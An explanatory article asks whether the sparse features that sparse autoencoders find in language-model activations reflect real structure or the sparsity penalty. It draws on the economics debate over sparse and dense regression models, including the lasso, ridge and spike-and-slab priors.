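# Sparse features in language model activations: real structure or a product of the sparsity penalty?

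## Sparse models, dense models and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to interpret the internal states of a language model. For each token (a word or a piece of one) the model reads, every layer computes a long list of numbers that means little to a human reader. The SAE rewrites this list as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Many of these items make sense to people. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes some that were active only on apostrophes, on full stops or on the word "the". But the SAE's training procedure penalises or forbids using many items at once, so the small number of active items may reflect that procedure rather than how many concepts the language model is using at that moment.

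The same question comes up in statistics whenever a forecaster has more candidate predictors than the data can support. A sparse model gives non-zero weight to only a few of the possible terms, while a dense model gives some weight to most of them, usually a small amount each. A method built for fitting sparse models will produce one almost regardless of the data. The economists Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri tried to use the data to choose between the two kinds of model. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018) reports that a clear sparse pattern appeared in only one of their six datasets.

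### Lasso and ridge

Linear regression predicts a quantity y as a weighted sum of predictors X, and the weights β are its coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the β that best fits the data in hand. With many predictors and few observations, that fit follows the noise and predicts badly. The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and the two standard penalties look almost the same on paper:

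ridge: minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ βⱼ²

lasso: minimise ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients (an L2 penalty), and the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values (an L1 penalty). The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods pull the estimates towards zero, which is called shrinkage, but only the lasso regularly makes some of them exactly zero. As a coefficient gets small, its square gets small much faster, so reducing it all the way to zero barely lowers the ridge penalty. The L1 penalty falls at the same rate however small the coefficient is, so the lasso sets a coefficient to zero when keeping it would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty.

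The contrast between ridge and the lasso is sharpest when the predictors are uncorrelated and on a common scale. Tibshirani (1996) worked out this case in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. Ridge multiplies every least-squares estimate by the same fraction. The lasso reduces the size of every estimate by the same amount, and sets any estimate smaller than that amount to zero. Best subset selection, an older method, leaves the largest estimates unchanged and sets the others to zero.

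Each penalty also corresponds to a prior, which is the distribution assumed for the coefficients before anyone has seen the data. If the prior is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and centred on zero, the best estimate is the ridge estimate, and Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the matching λ as the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. The lasso estimate is the most probable set of coefficients under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian. *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) gives the matching penalty as λ = 2σ²/b, where σ² is the noise variance and b is the spread of the Laplace distribution. A Laplace prior therefore suits problems where a few coefficients are large and many are negligible, while a Gaussian prior suits those where most coefficients matter a little. Neither prior gives any probability to a coefficient being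 exactly zero, so the lasso produces zeros only because it reports the single most probable set of coefficients.

### One hundred coefficients

A small example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose an experiment measures 100 coefficients separately, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the total squared signal is 1. The signal could be dense, with every coefficient equal to 0.1, or sparse, with one coefficient equal to 1 and the other 99 equal to zero.

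Halving every estimate is ridge with λ = 1, the value Hastie's formula gives here because the noise variance and the average squared coefficient are both 0.01 in both cases. In the dense case, halving leaves each coefficient short by 0.05 on average, which adds 0.0025 to the squared error, and the halved noise adds another 0.0025. The total over 100 coefficients is 0.50. In the sparse case, the one large coefficient loses half its size, which adds 0.25, and the halved noise adds 0.25 over all 100 coefficients, so the total is also 0.50.

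Setting every estimate of size 0.3 or less to zero removes nearly all the noise in the sparse case, but in the dense case it removes nearly all the signal, and the few estimates that remain are there because noise inflated them.

| Rule | Error, dense case | Error, sparse case | Non-zero estimates, dense case | Non-zero estimates, sparse case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the estimates alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
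| Halve every estimate (ridge) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep only those above 0.3 in size | 1.11 | 0.04 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Subtract 0.3 from each size, stop at zero (lasso) | 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

(All entries are expected values.)

Which method is better depends on whether the true coefficients are sparse or dense. Thresholding beats halving by more than ten to one in the sparse case, but in the dense case it does worse than leaving the estimates alone. The last two columns are more relevant to whether sparse features reflect real structure. Thresholding returns about two non-zero coefficients when all 100 are real and about one when only one is, so someone who saw only the count could not tell whether the data came from the dense or the sparse case.

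Tibshirani's own simulations have the same feature. He generated small datasets with eight predictors and compared the methods by their median squared error. When all eight coefficients were equal and modest in size, ridge scored 2.30, the lasso 5.30 and subset selection 9.05. When one coefficient was large and seven were zero, the order reversed, with ridge scoring 3.53, the lasso 0.89 and subset selection 0.64. He tuned the lasso by cross-validation, which checks predictions on held-out data. It set an average of 3.0 coefficients to zero in both settings, although none were truly zero in the first and seven were in the second.

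The lasso's inventor has defended sparse methods as a "bet on sparsity", in a passage that Gelman (2013) posted and discussed. If the truth is sparse "in some basis", L1 methods can estimate it efficiently. If the truth is dense, no method will recover it without a great deal of data per parameter, so little is lost by betting on sparsity. Gelman wondered how that reasoning applies in social science, where he thinks no coefficient is truly zero. The argument is a good reason to choose a sparse method, but it isn't evidence that the coefficients the method sets to zero are truly zero. A signal can also combine sparse and dense parts. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao studied signals that are the sum of a few large coefficients and very many small ones, which both the lasso and ridge handle poorly.

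### Activations and superposition

In a language model, the thing to describe is an activation, the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers usually take activations from either the residual stream or the MLP. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer (the standard architecture) reads from and adds to. The MLP is the feed-forward block inside a layer, and its hidden units are called MLP neurons.

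Interpreting a model's neurons one at a time often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a one-layer model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a model represents each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is Korean") as a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, if it can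 tolerate some interference between them.

Sparsity makes the interference tolerable. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. In this arrangement, a feature at full strength adds about 0.31 of that strength to each of its two neighbours and a negative amount to the other two features. The network's output step sets negative numbers to zero, and a small offset can remove the 0.31. This works when one feature is present at a time. With three or four present at once, the interference adds up, and the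 network can no longer identify which features caused it.

Later work describes the cases in between. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of network. The first represents no more features than it has dimensions, so it can keep them all perpendicular. The second represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out, and the third represents every feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the overlap between directions as the distortion that comes with greater capacity.

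If real models use superposition, their features must be sparse, or the scheme would not work. The superposition hypothesis is therefore a reason to look for sparse descriptions. The toy networks do not establish that real models use superposition. The experimenters chose sparse inputs for them, and Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Bricken and colleagues gave a second reason to look for sparse descriptions, a long-standing hypothesis that many hidden variables in the natural world are sparse. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they thought that the recurrence of similar features in different models pointed to the former.

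### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, it should be possible to learn the set by looking at enough activations. The autoencoder does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer vector z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline:

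z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The W's are matrices and the b's are offset vectors, all learned during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one hidden unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, and each latent has one column of W_dec, which is its direction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. A latent is active on a token when its entry in z is above zero, and the average number of active latents per token is called L0. A latent may or may not match a feature of the language model. Dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained up to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained 16 million on GPT-4.

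The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error and the second is λ times the L1 penalty, the same penalty as in the lasso. With the dictionary held fixed, choosing z is a lasso problem in which the dictionary directions are the predictors and the activation is the target. The encoder approximates the solution in one pass, whereas a lasso routine would search for it. The lasso takes the predictors as given and assumes that the truth is sparse in that basis, but training an SAE also chooses the predictors. Training can adjust the directions until a few of them are enough to reconstruct each activation well, so the penalty can produce sparsity through the choice of dictionary as well as the choice of z.

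The L1 penalty shrinks latent values, as the lasso shrinks coefficients. In the sparse case above, subtracting 0.3 from the one real coefficient raised the error from 0.04 to 0.10. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and re-optimising their values for reconstruction alone. In the L1 autoencoders, the values rose on average. An autoencoder can also halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

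These defects led researchers to replace L1 with rules that act on the number of active latents directly.

The TopK rule, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. It has no penalty term because k fixes the number of nonzero entries.

BatchTopK applies the sparsity limit to a whole batch of tokens. It keeps the n × k largest latent activations in a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get more than k latents and others fewer. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports counts ranging from one latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The lowest counts were on the marker that opens every text, which carries little information.

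In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Below the threshold the latent is off, and above it the value passes through unshrunk. The penalty is the number of active latents multiplied by λ, a coefficient the researcher chooses. According to the paper's gradient formula, training raises a latent's threshold until the reconstruction benefit of its weakest activations equals λ.

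TopK resembles subset selection in regression with a fixed number of predictors, and JumpReLU resembles subset selection with a penalty for each predictor included. Each rule also implies a prior on the latents, and *Priors in Time* (2025) derives this prior for TopK and BatchTopK.

A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 activates at most 32 latents for any input. The encoder computes one number per latent, perhaps 100,000 of them, then keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. If a ReLU follows, any negatives among the 32 become zero too. This holds whether the input is a GPT-2 activation, a photograph or the output of a random number generator. With ordinary values of k, the largest entries are almost always positive, so the count is nearly always exactly 32. An L0 of 32 from this autoencoder therefore reflects the choice of k rather than any property of the input. BatchTopK fixes the average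 count in the same way, but not how the count varies between tokens. With L1 and JumpReLU, the count depends on both the data and the chosen weight of the sparsity penalty.

Reconstruction error can differ between language and noise. If 32 latents rebuild real activations much better than they rebuild noise with the same overall spread, then the activations have some structure that noise lacks. This doesn't show that the dictionary contains the model's own features. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing a latent at every point of the space. It would have the best possible sparsity and reconstruction scores but be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies,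 notes more generally that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate outcome.

A forced rule can still be useful. *Position* (2025), which supports using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, grants that each z is "forced to be sparse", but adds that forcing it often yields latents that capture single concepts. That is an empirical claim about what the latents mean, and it needs evidence other than the count.

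### Where a sparse description can come from

Suppose an SAE reconstructs a model's activations well with few latents, and the latents look meaningful. The sparsity could have come from at least three places.

One is the fitting objective, as with TopK on noise.

Sparsity can also come from the text. Any given passage has very few of the properties a passage could have. For example, most tokens are not Korean, not part of an HTTP request and not an apostrophe. The plainest case is the bottom of a language model, where each activation, ignoring information about position, is a row from a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. A dictionary made of those rows describes each activation exactly with a single latent, even if the table is filled with random numbers. The description is then perfectly sparse and its latents are easy to interpret, since each one stands for a token, even though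 the model has learned nothing.

The last possibility is that the model may have learned to compute with many features, using only a few at a time. This is the possibility that interests interpretability researchers, and it is the hardest to isolate because the objective and the text are present in every ordinary experiment. It is also hard to separate from the effect of the text, because training on sparse data encourages a model to learn sparse features.

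Separating these explanations requires null comparisons, in which researchers repeat a measurement after removing or randomising the structure in question. Feeding noise to the autoencoder leaves only the objective. Feeding real text to a language model with random weights leaves the objective and the text but removes the learning. Randomising parts of the autoencoder itself tests whether the result depends on the trained dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly treat random dictionaries and random language models as challenges to different sources of apparent interpretability. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), whose title states its finding, gives reason to take the text seriously as a rival explanation.

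### Few latents per token, few latents per task

"Sparse" has two meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is often used as evidence for the other. The first is that few latents are active on each token, which L0 measures and the training rules enforce. The second is that few latents matter for a given task, such as recognising the sentiment of a review or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The training objective has no term for this second kind of sparsity.

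A representation can be sparse on each token even when a task depends on many of its latents, and the reverse is also possible. The infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 is as sparse per token as possible, but reading sentiment from it would require an unlimited number of latents, because it would take every one that ever activates on a positive review. Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data along perpendicular directions of greatest variance, has nearly every component non-zero on every token, yet a task could depend on just one of them.

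Finding that a task depends on only a few latents is more informative, because the training objective does not enforce sparsity per task. Cunningham and colleagues looked for this in sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M, a small open model, on one sentence and on a variant with a different name. Then they copied latent values from the variant into the original run, a few latents at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the variant. To reach a given closeness, they needed to copy fewer latents from the sparse dictionary than principal components. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty showed no such advantage, so the penalty contributed to the advantage even though its formula does not guarantee one. With stronger penalties, the reconstruction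 got worse and the edits could not bring the predictions as close to the target. The comparison covers one simple task and does not include an untrained language model, so it cannot show whether the advantage came from the text or from learning.

Gao and colleagues measured the second kind of sparsity without choosing a task. They removed single latents from an activation in GPT-2 small and recorded how many of the model's output scores changed over 16 token positions. The effective share was 10 to 14%, against about 60% when they removed single coordinates of the residual stream. They also varied k, the number of active latents per token. Raising k reduces the first kind of sparsity, but it made the latents' effects sparser until k reached 512, in a space of 768 dimensions, where the trend reversed.

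## Six economic datasets tested for sparsity

The lasso favours sparse models and ridge regression always gives dense ones, so testing which kind the data support requires a model that can be either. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri built one and applied it to six datasets that other economists had already analysed, on subjects ranging from industrial production to murder rates. They published the results in *Econometrica* in 2021.

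### A prior that allows both answers

The model is a linear regression:

yₜ = uₜ′φ + xₜ′β + εₜ

Here yₜ is the quantity to predict, such as the growth of industrial production in month t, and εₜ is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The vector uₜ holds terms the researcher always includes, such as a constant. The vector xₜ holds the k candidate predictors, each rescaled to a variance of one. The aim is to learn how many of the k coefficients in β differ from zero.

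Each coefficient has a spike-and-slab prior:

βᵢ = 0, with probability 1 − q

βᵢ ~ N(0, σ²γ²), with probability q

The spike is the lump of probability at exactly zero, and the slab is the Gaussian distribution of the non-zero coefficients. The inclusion probability q is the chance that a given predictor has a non-zero coefficient. The parameter γ² sets the width of the slab, so a small γ² shrinks the included coefficients strongly toward zero. When q = 1 the model is ridge regression, and when q is near zero it uses only a handful of predictors.

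The separate shrinkage parameter makes the test fair because it lets the model keep a predictor but shrink its coefficient. If dropping predictors were the only way to avoid overfitting, the model would have to drop most of them to forecast well, and "sparsity would emerge almost by construction", as the authors put it. They report similar results with a slab made of two Gaussians of different widths, though critics have since questioned how much the results depend on the slab.

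The authors treated both q and γ² as unknown. They gave q a uniform prior between 0 and 1, which makes every model size from 0 to k equally probable before anyone looks at the data. With 130 candidates, for example, the models with five or fewer predictors start with a combined probability of 6/131, a little under 5%. A prior for γ² is harder to choose directly, because a sensible width depends on how many predictors share the work. The authors therefore put a uniform prior on R², the share of the variance of y that the candidate predictors explain, and linked it to the other quantities:

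R² = qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1)

The product qk is the expected number of included predictors. Each adds γ² to the variance of y, in units of the noise variance, and the 1 in the denominator is the noise variance.

For a given R², this formula ties the amount of shrinkage to the number of predictors. With 130 candidate predictors and an R² of 0.25, qkγ² must equal one third. If q is 0.05, the expected number of predictors included is 6.5 and γ² is about 0.051. If q is 1, the same explanatory power is spread over all 130 predictors and γ² is about 0.0026, one twentieth as large. The typical size of a non-zero coefficient is about 0.23σ in the first case and 0.05σ in the second.

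The model shrinks each coefficient more when it includes more predictors. Given the set of included predictors, it estimates their coefficients by ridge regression with a penalty of 1/γ², which is 19.5 in the small model and 390 in the full one. With 659 observations, as in the industrial production data, and uncorrelated predictors, the small model keeps 97% of each least-squares estimate and the full model keeps 63%.

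A sampling algorithm fits the model by drawing thousands of combinations of q, γ², coefficients and included predictors. Each combination appears in proportion to its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data. The share of draws that include a given predictor is that predictor's own probability of inclusion. It can be far above or below q, which describes the whole pool of predictors.

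The prior gives every model size the same probability, so the posterior probability of a size depends only on how probable the data are under it. That probability is the product of the probabilities forecast for each observation given the earlier ones. A large model that overfits the early observations will forecast the later ones badly and get a low posterior probability, so the procedure does not favour large models simply because they fit better.

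### Simulated data with a known answer

Before using real data, the authors checked whether the method could recover a degree of sparsity that they had set. They generated datasets with 200 observations and 100 candidate predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had non-zero coefficients. Neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.75, and the correlation fell with distance. Together, the predictors explained 5%, 25% or 50% of the variance of y, which is about the range in the real datasets. They simulated 100 datasets for each of the nine combinations of sparsity and explained variance.

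When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the most probable value of q was usually close to the true share of non-zero coefficients, even when all 100 were non-zero. When they explained only 5%, the estimates clustered at zero whatever the true share. Adding predictors improves the fit little when the signal is weak, so the method errs towards sparsity. A sparse result is therefore less reliable when the predictors explain little of the variance, while a dense result is harder to attribute to weak signals.

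On the same datasets, the lasso with a standard theoretical formula for the penalty came reasonably close to the true number of predictors only when that number was small and the signal was strong. When all 100 predictors mattered, it set far too many coefficients to zero.

The size of the penalty explains why. For 100 predictors and 200 observations, the formula gives about 0.27σ. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the lasso would set any estimate smaller than that to zero. With five active predictors that explain half the variance, a typical active coefficient is about 0.45σ, and most of the important ones survive. With 100 active predictors and the same total signal, a typical coefficient is only about 0.1σ. The lasso applies the cutoff to each coefficient separately, so it discards nearly all of them even though together they explain half the variance. Correlations in the simulated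 data make the cutoff less exact, but the comparison still roughly holds.

The authors also ran simulations that violated the method's assumptions. They drew the non-zero coefficients from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian, and used heavy-tailed noise whose variance changed with the predictors. The estimates of q were still close to the true values. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Supplement to "Economic Predictions with Big Data"*, report the same result for coefficients drawn from a Laplace distribution and from distributions with two peaks.

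The supplement also covers a case that is probably closer to real economies, where few effects are exactly zero. Five predictors had sizeable coefficients and the other 95 had tiny ones, with a combined effect equal to 2.5% of the noise variance. The method still returned a q close to 5%. So small effects lead it to report a dense model only if together they improve the forecasts.

The method can give a dense estimate when the truth is sparse. This happened in simulated data built from a few hidden factors. The active predictors matched these factors exactly or almost exactly, while each of the many inactive predictors was a noisy mixture of them. Averaging enough noisy mixtures cancels the noise and recovers the factors, so a dense combination of inactive predictors could replace the active ones. When the active predictors explained 25% of the variance of y, the estimate of q was often high.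 When they explained 50%, the method still gave the right answer. It also gave the right answer when every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.9, because the inactive predictors then mostly duplicated each other.

Giannone and colleagues doubt that the high estimates in this case count as errors, since they designed the data so that a dense model would approximate the sparse one well. That view is reasonable for forecasting, but the high estimates are a limitation for anyone who wants to know which variables generated the data.

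### The six datasets

The datasets differ greatly in size and shape. The growth data have 60 candidate predictors for 90 countries, while the stock return data have 144 for about 1.4 million observations.

| Data | Quantity to predict | Candidate predictors | Observations | Posterior of q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US industrial production | Monthly growth, 1960–2014 | 130 lagged economic indicators | 659 months | Peaks near 0.23 |
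| Growth across countries | Average GDP growth, 1960–1985 | 60 social, institutional and geographical measures | 90 countries | Peaks at 1 |
| US equity premium | Annual return on shares above Treasury bills | 16 lagged financial and economic indicators | 68 years | Peaks at 1, but nearly flat |
| US stock returns | Monthly returns of individual firms | 144 indicators built from 36 firm characteristics | About 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
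| Crime | Murder rates in US states | 284 controls and transformations of them | 576 state-years | Close to 0 |
| Court rulings | Decisions against government takings of property | 138 characteristics of judges and their interactions | 312 circuit-years | Peaks at 1 |

Of the six datasets, only the crime data clearly support a sparse model. They come from a well-known study of whether legalised abortion reduced crime, and the regression always includes the abortion rate and a dummy variable for each year. The sparsity is among the other 284 variables, most of which are squares, differences, products and trends of a much shorter list of controls. Even the most frequently included of these, income squared, appears in only 65% of the posterior draws. Another appears in about 10%, and the rest are much rarer.

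The results for the growth data differ most from earlier work. *High Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models* (2011) applied the lasso to data from the same source. The lasso selected a measure of political instability and the black-market premium on foreign exchange under one choice of penalty, and only the black-market premium when the penalty was chosen iteratively. The paper took these results as firm support for a standard theory of growth. In the six-dataset test, the prior allowed shrinkage as well as selection, and the most probable value of q was 1, which keeps all 60 candidate variables.

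The equity premium data are weak evidence for or against sparsity. Their posterior peaks at 1 but barely departs from the uniform prior, because 68 annual observations of a nearly unpredictable series provide little information about how many predictors matter. The stock return data provide evidence against very small models, since the sampling algorithm produced none with fewer than ten predictors.

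The court result differs between versions of the study. In a March 2019 draft, the posterior for q peaked somewhere between 0 and 1. In the published version, where the regression always includes year and circuit dummies and a time trend for each circuit, it peaks at 1. Neither version favours a handful of predictors, but the exact value of q for this dataset is not reliable.

The formula for R² builds a trade-off between selection and shrinkage into the prior, and this trade-off is sharper in the posterior across the datasets. Models with many predictors fit well only with strong shrinkage.

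### How many predictors, and which ones

The most probable q for industrial production is 0.23, which corresponds to about 30 of the 130 candidates, but the data do not determine which 30.

An average inclusion probability of 0.23 could mean that every draw consists of the same 30 of the 130 predictors, that each predictor appears in 23% of the draws, or anything in between. The degree of sparsity is the same in each case, but only the first identifies which predictors matter. The paper plots the inclusion probability of every predictor as a strip of colour, with white for zero. If a particular 30 had mattered, about 100 strips would have been nearly white. Almost none were, because most predictors were in some draws and out of others. The stock return data also had a most probable q below 1 and no group of predictors that the draws consistently left out.

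In the 2019 draft's results for industrial production, a few predictors appear in the model at every value of q, whether the model is small or large. The draft describes the best forecast as a weighted average of models that each use a different set of 20 to 50 predictors. The uncertainty is mostly about which predictors to add to the few that always appear.

Correlation among the predictors is a likely reason for this uncertainty. Suppose two employment series carry nearly the same information and only one belongs in the equation. A model with either series forecasts about equally well, so the posterior splits its weight between them, and each gets an inclusion probability near one half. With 130 overlapping indicators of the same economy, this happens many times. The true model could therefore be sparse even though the data are not enough to identify its predictors. But a forecaster who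 reports a single list of predictors is claiming more than the data support.

A strong prior in favor of small models can produce such a list. The 2019 draft replaced the uniform prior on q with one that gave only a 5% probability to models with more than three predictors, and less than 1% to models with five or more. Patterns of sparsity then became clearer in all six datasets, with the smallest change in the stock return results. For industrial production, the candidate predictors now separated into those always, sometimes and never included in the model. The posterior had almost no weight on values of q above 0.15.

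The strict prior had only removed the larger models from consideration, where many different sets of predictors did equally well. It had uncovered no new information, since the inclusion probabilities for a given low value of q were nearly the same as before. The share of variance explained also fell substantially.

### Forecasts on data the model had not seen

The posterior measures predictive accuracy only indirectly, so the authors also compared the methods' forecasts. For industrial production, they fitted each method on data from 1960 to 1969 and forecast the twelve months of 1970. They then added a year to the data and repeated the exercise, 45 times in all. For growth, they fitted each method on a random half of the countries and predicted growth in the other half, 100 times. They tested the methods on the other datasets in similar ways.

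The methods in the contest fall along a scale from no restriction to a single small model:

- the full average, which combines models of every size, weighted by posterior probability
- the same kind of average restricted to models with at most five or at most ten predictors
- the single most probable model with at most five or ten predictors
- small models chosen by other means, including several versions of the lasso and of forward selection, which adds predictors one at a time
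- ridge regression on all the candidates

The authors scored the methods by mean squared error, which measures how far the central forecast was from the outcome, and by log predictive score, which measures how much probability density the whole forecast put on the outcome. The log predictive score therefore also penalises overconfident forecasts.

Averaging only small models generally made the forecasts worse, except on the crime data. Choosing one small model usually made them even worse. A single model with five predictors omits whatever the other models would have added, and this loss is larger for small models because they overlap less than large ones do. The lasso and forward selection beat the full average in only a few cases, by small margins.

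The comparison with the lasso is more reliable for squared error than for the log score. The lasso produces a central forecast but no standard measure of the uncertainty around it. Its log score therefore relied on approximations of that uncertainty, which ignored the chance that the lasso had selected the wrong variables. This makes its forecasts look overconfident and can lower its log score. The squared errors do not depend on these approximations and gave the same overall ranking.

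Several of the datasets complicate the general result. On the crime data, small models forecast well, which agrees with the low estimate of q and makes it less likely that the estimate is just a product of weak signals. On the stock return data, the choice of method hardly matters. An earlier draft plots the errors on an ordinary scale, and those of all the methods fall between about 0.971 and 0.9725, a difference of less than 0.2%. Accuracy also varies little with model size for the equity premium. On the court data, ridge regression has comparatively poor central forecasts but a good log score, because its forecasts are more spread out and the score penalizes their misses less.

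Sparse and dense models can perform almost equally well, as they did on industrial production. In the 2019 draft, the best q was about 0.25. A model with this q gave each month's outcome about two-thirds of a percent more probability than the fully dense model did, which compounds to a factor of about 80 over 659 months. But a model with q near 0.05, or only six or seven expected predictors, did about as well as the fully dense one, so a researcher who compared only those two would have had no reason to prefer either.

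The paper also compares the full average with the single model that, in hindsight, forecast best over all the test periods for each dataset. The full average's mean squared error was higher than this model's by 25% for industrial production, 29% for growth, 45% for the court rulings and under 5% for crime. Nobody could have chosen these models in advance, and part of their advantage is luck, since each was the best of a very large number of candidates. The gaps are therefore an upper limit on what better selection could gain. A good single model may still exist that the available data are too few to identify.

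### Weak support for sparse models

The published study concludes that "the empirical support for low-dimensional models is generally weak", and that even where the support looks stronger, the data usually cannot identify the relevant predictors. It argues that sparsity should be checked against the data rather than assumed, because economic theory gives no general reason to expect that only a few variables will help to predict an outcome.

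This claim is weaker than saying that economies are dense. The estimate for industrial production leaves out about three-quarters of the candidate predictors on average, so the data there support neither a handful of predictors nor all of them. A sparse process can also look dense when many irrelevant variables carry the same information as the relevant ones, as in the simulations with hidden factors. Forecasting accuracy cannot distinguish such a process from a dense one, and the authors warn against treating the predictors as causes. The results also apply only to the variables as economists recorded them, since the same relationship could be sparse with a different choice of variables.

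"Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity" argues that even a reader who distrusts its assumption about the non-zero coefficients should at least accept that some reasonable priors do not lead to sparse results.

More recent results differ across economic datasets. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) also puts a uniform prior on the inclusion probability, in a model of asset prices. It finds strong evidence for many factors, and a prior favouring few makes the results worse. *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* (2026) forecasts several macroeconomic series jointly, and its best forecasts mostly came from a prior that allowed zero coefficients and ruled out explosive behaviour.

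## Economists' replies: does the answer depend on the prior?

The six-dataset test estimates from the data how many coefficients are non-zero, but it assumes the non-zero ones follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, reran the model on five of the datasets, leaving out the stock returns. They argue that the Gaussian assumption makes economic data look less sparse than they are.

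### Zero, or almost zero

The original paper reported how often each predictor entered the model, but not how large its coefficient was when it did. Fava and Lopes looked at the coefficients. In the equity premium data, predictors 4 and 8 (of 16) appear in 46% and 44% of posterior draws. When they appear, their coefficients cluster tightly around zero and are positive about as often as negative. An economist who saw those coefficients would probably drop both predictors. Fava and Lopes conclude that the model does not separate predictors it should exclude from those with negligible coefficients. If so, the inclusion probabilities are too high and may obscure a sparse pattern.

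A short calculation shows when this happens. Take a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others, and let z be its least-squares estimate divided by the standard error. With n observations and given values of q and γ², the odds that the model includes it are approximately

odds = q/(1 − q) × 1/√(1 + nγ²) × exp[(z²/2) × nγ²/(1 + nγ²)]

The middle factor is the penalty for including an irrelevant predictor. It is severe only when nγ² is large, that is, when the slab is wide compared with the standard error of the estimate. If the 16 equity premium predictors together explain 10% of the variance and q is one half, the penalty factor with 68 observations is only 0.72. A predictor whose estimate is exactly zero then still has a 42% probability of inclusion, and one with z = 1, an ordinary value for pure noise, has 48%. The industrial production data have 659 observations and 130 candidate predictors.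 With q at 0.23 and a quarter of the variance explained, a predictor whose estimate is exactly zero has about a 9% probability of inclusion.

An inclusion probability near one half therefore means very little in the equity premium data, since the uniform prior on q alone gives every predictor a 50% chance of inclusion. Fava and Lopes are right that 46% is no sign that a predictor matters. But Giannone and colleagues had already described this dataset as nearly uninformative about model size, so the point barely weakens their conclusions. The calculation also suggests that the Gaussian shape is not the main cause, since any slab about as wide as the standard error would be hard to distinguish from a spike at zero.

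### Predictors made of noise

As a more direct check, Fava and Lopes added two columns of random numbers to each dataset and refitted the model. They then replaced the Gaussian slab with a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails allow a few coefficients to be much larger than the rest.

| Data | Draws that include each random predictor | Effect of the heaviest-tailed slab |
| --- | --- | --- |
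| Crime | 1.6% and 3.9% | Same single dominant predictor |
| Industrial production | 12.2% and 21.1% | Only 7 of 130 predictors stay above 50% |
| Court rulings | 20.0% and 18.7% | Predictors above 50% fall from 106 to 30, of 138 |
| Growth across countries | 56.1% and 55.2% | Lower probabilities, similar ranking |
| US equity premium | 71.0% and 48.4% | Lower probabilities, similar ranking |

The model mostly excluded the random predictors in the first three datasets. In the growth data, both random predictors appeared in more than half the draws, though only four of the 60 real candidates appeared less often. The result was worst for the equity premium. One random predictor was included least often of all 18 predictors, but the other was included third most often, and its coefficient was negative in 95% of the draws that included it. A chance correlation in a short series can produce this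 result. Fava and Lopes generated only one pair of random predictors per dataset and acknowledge that another pair could give different inclusion rates.

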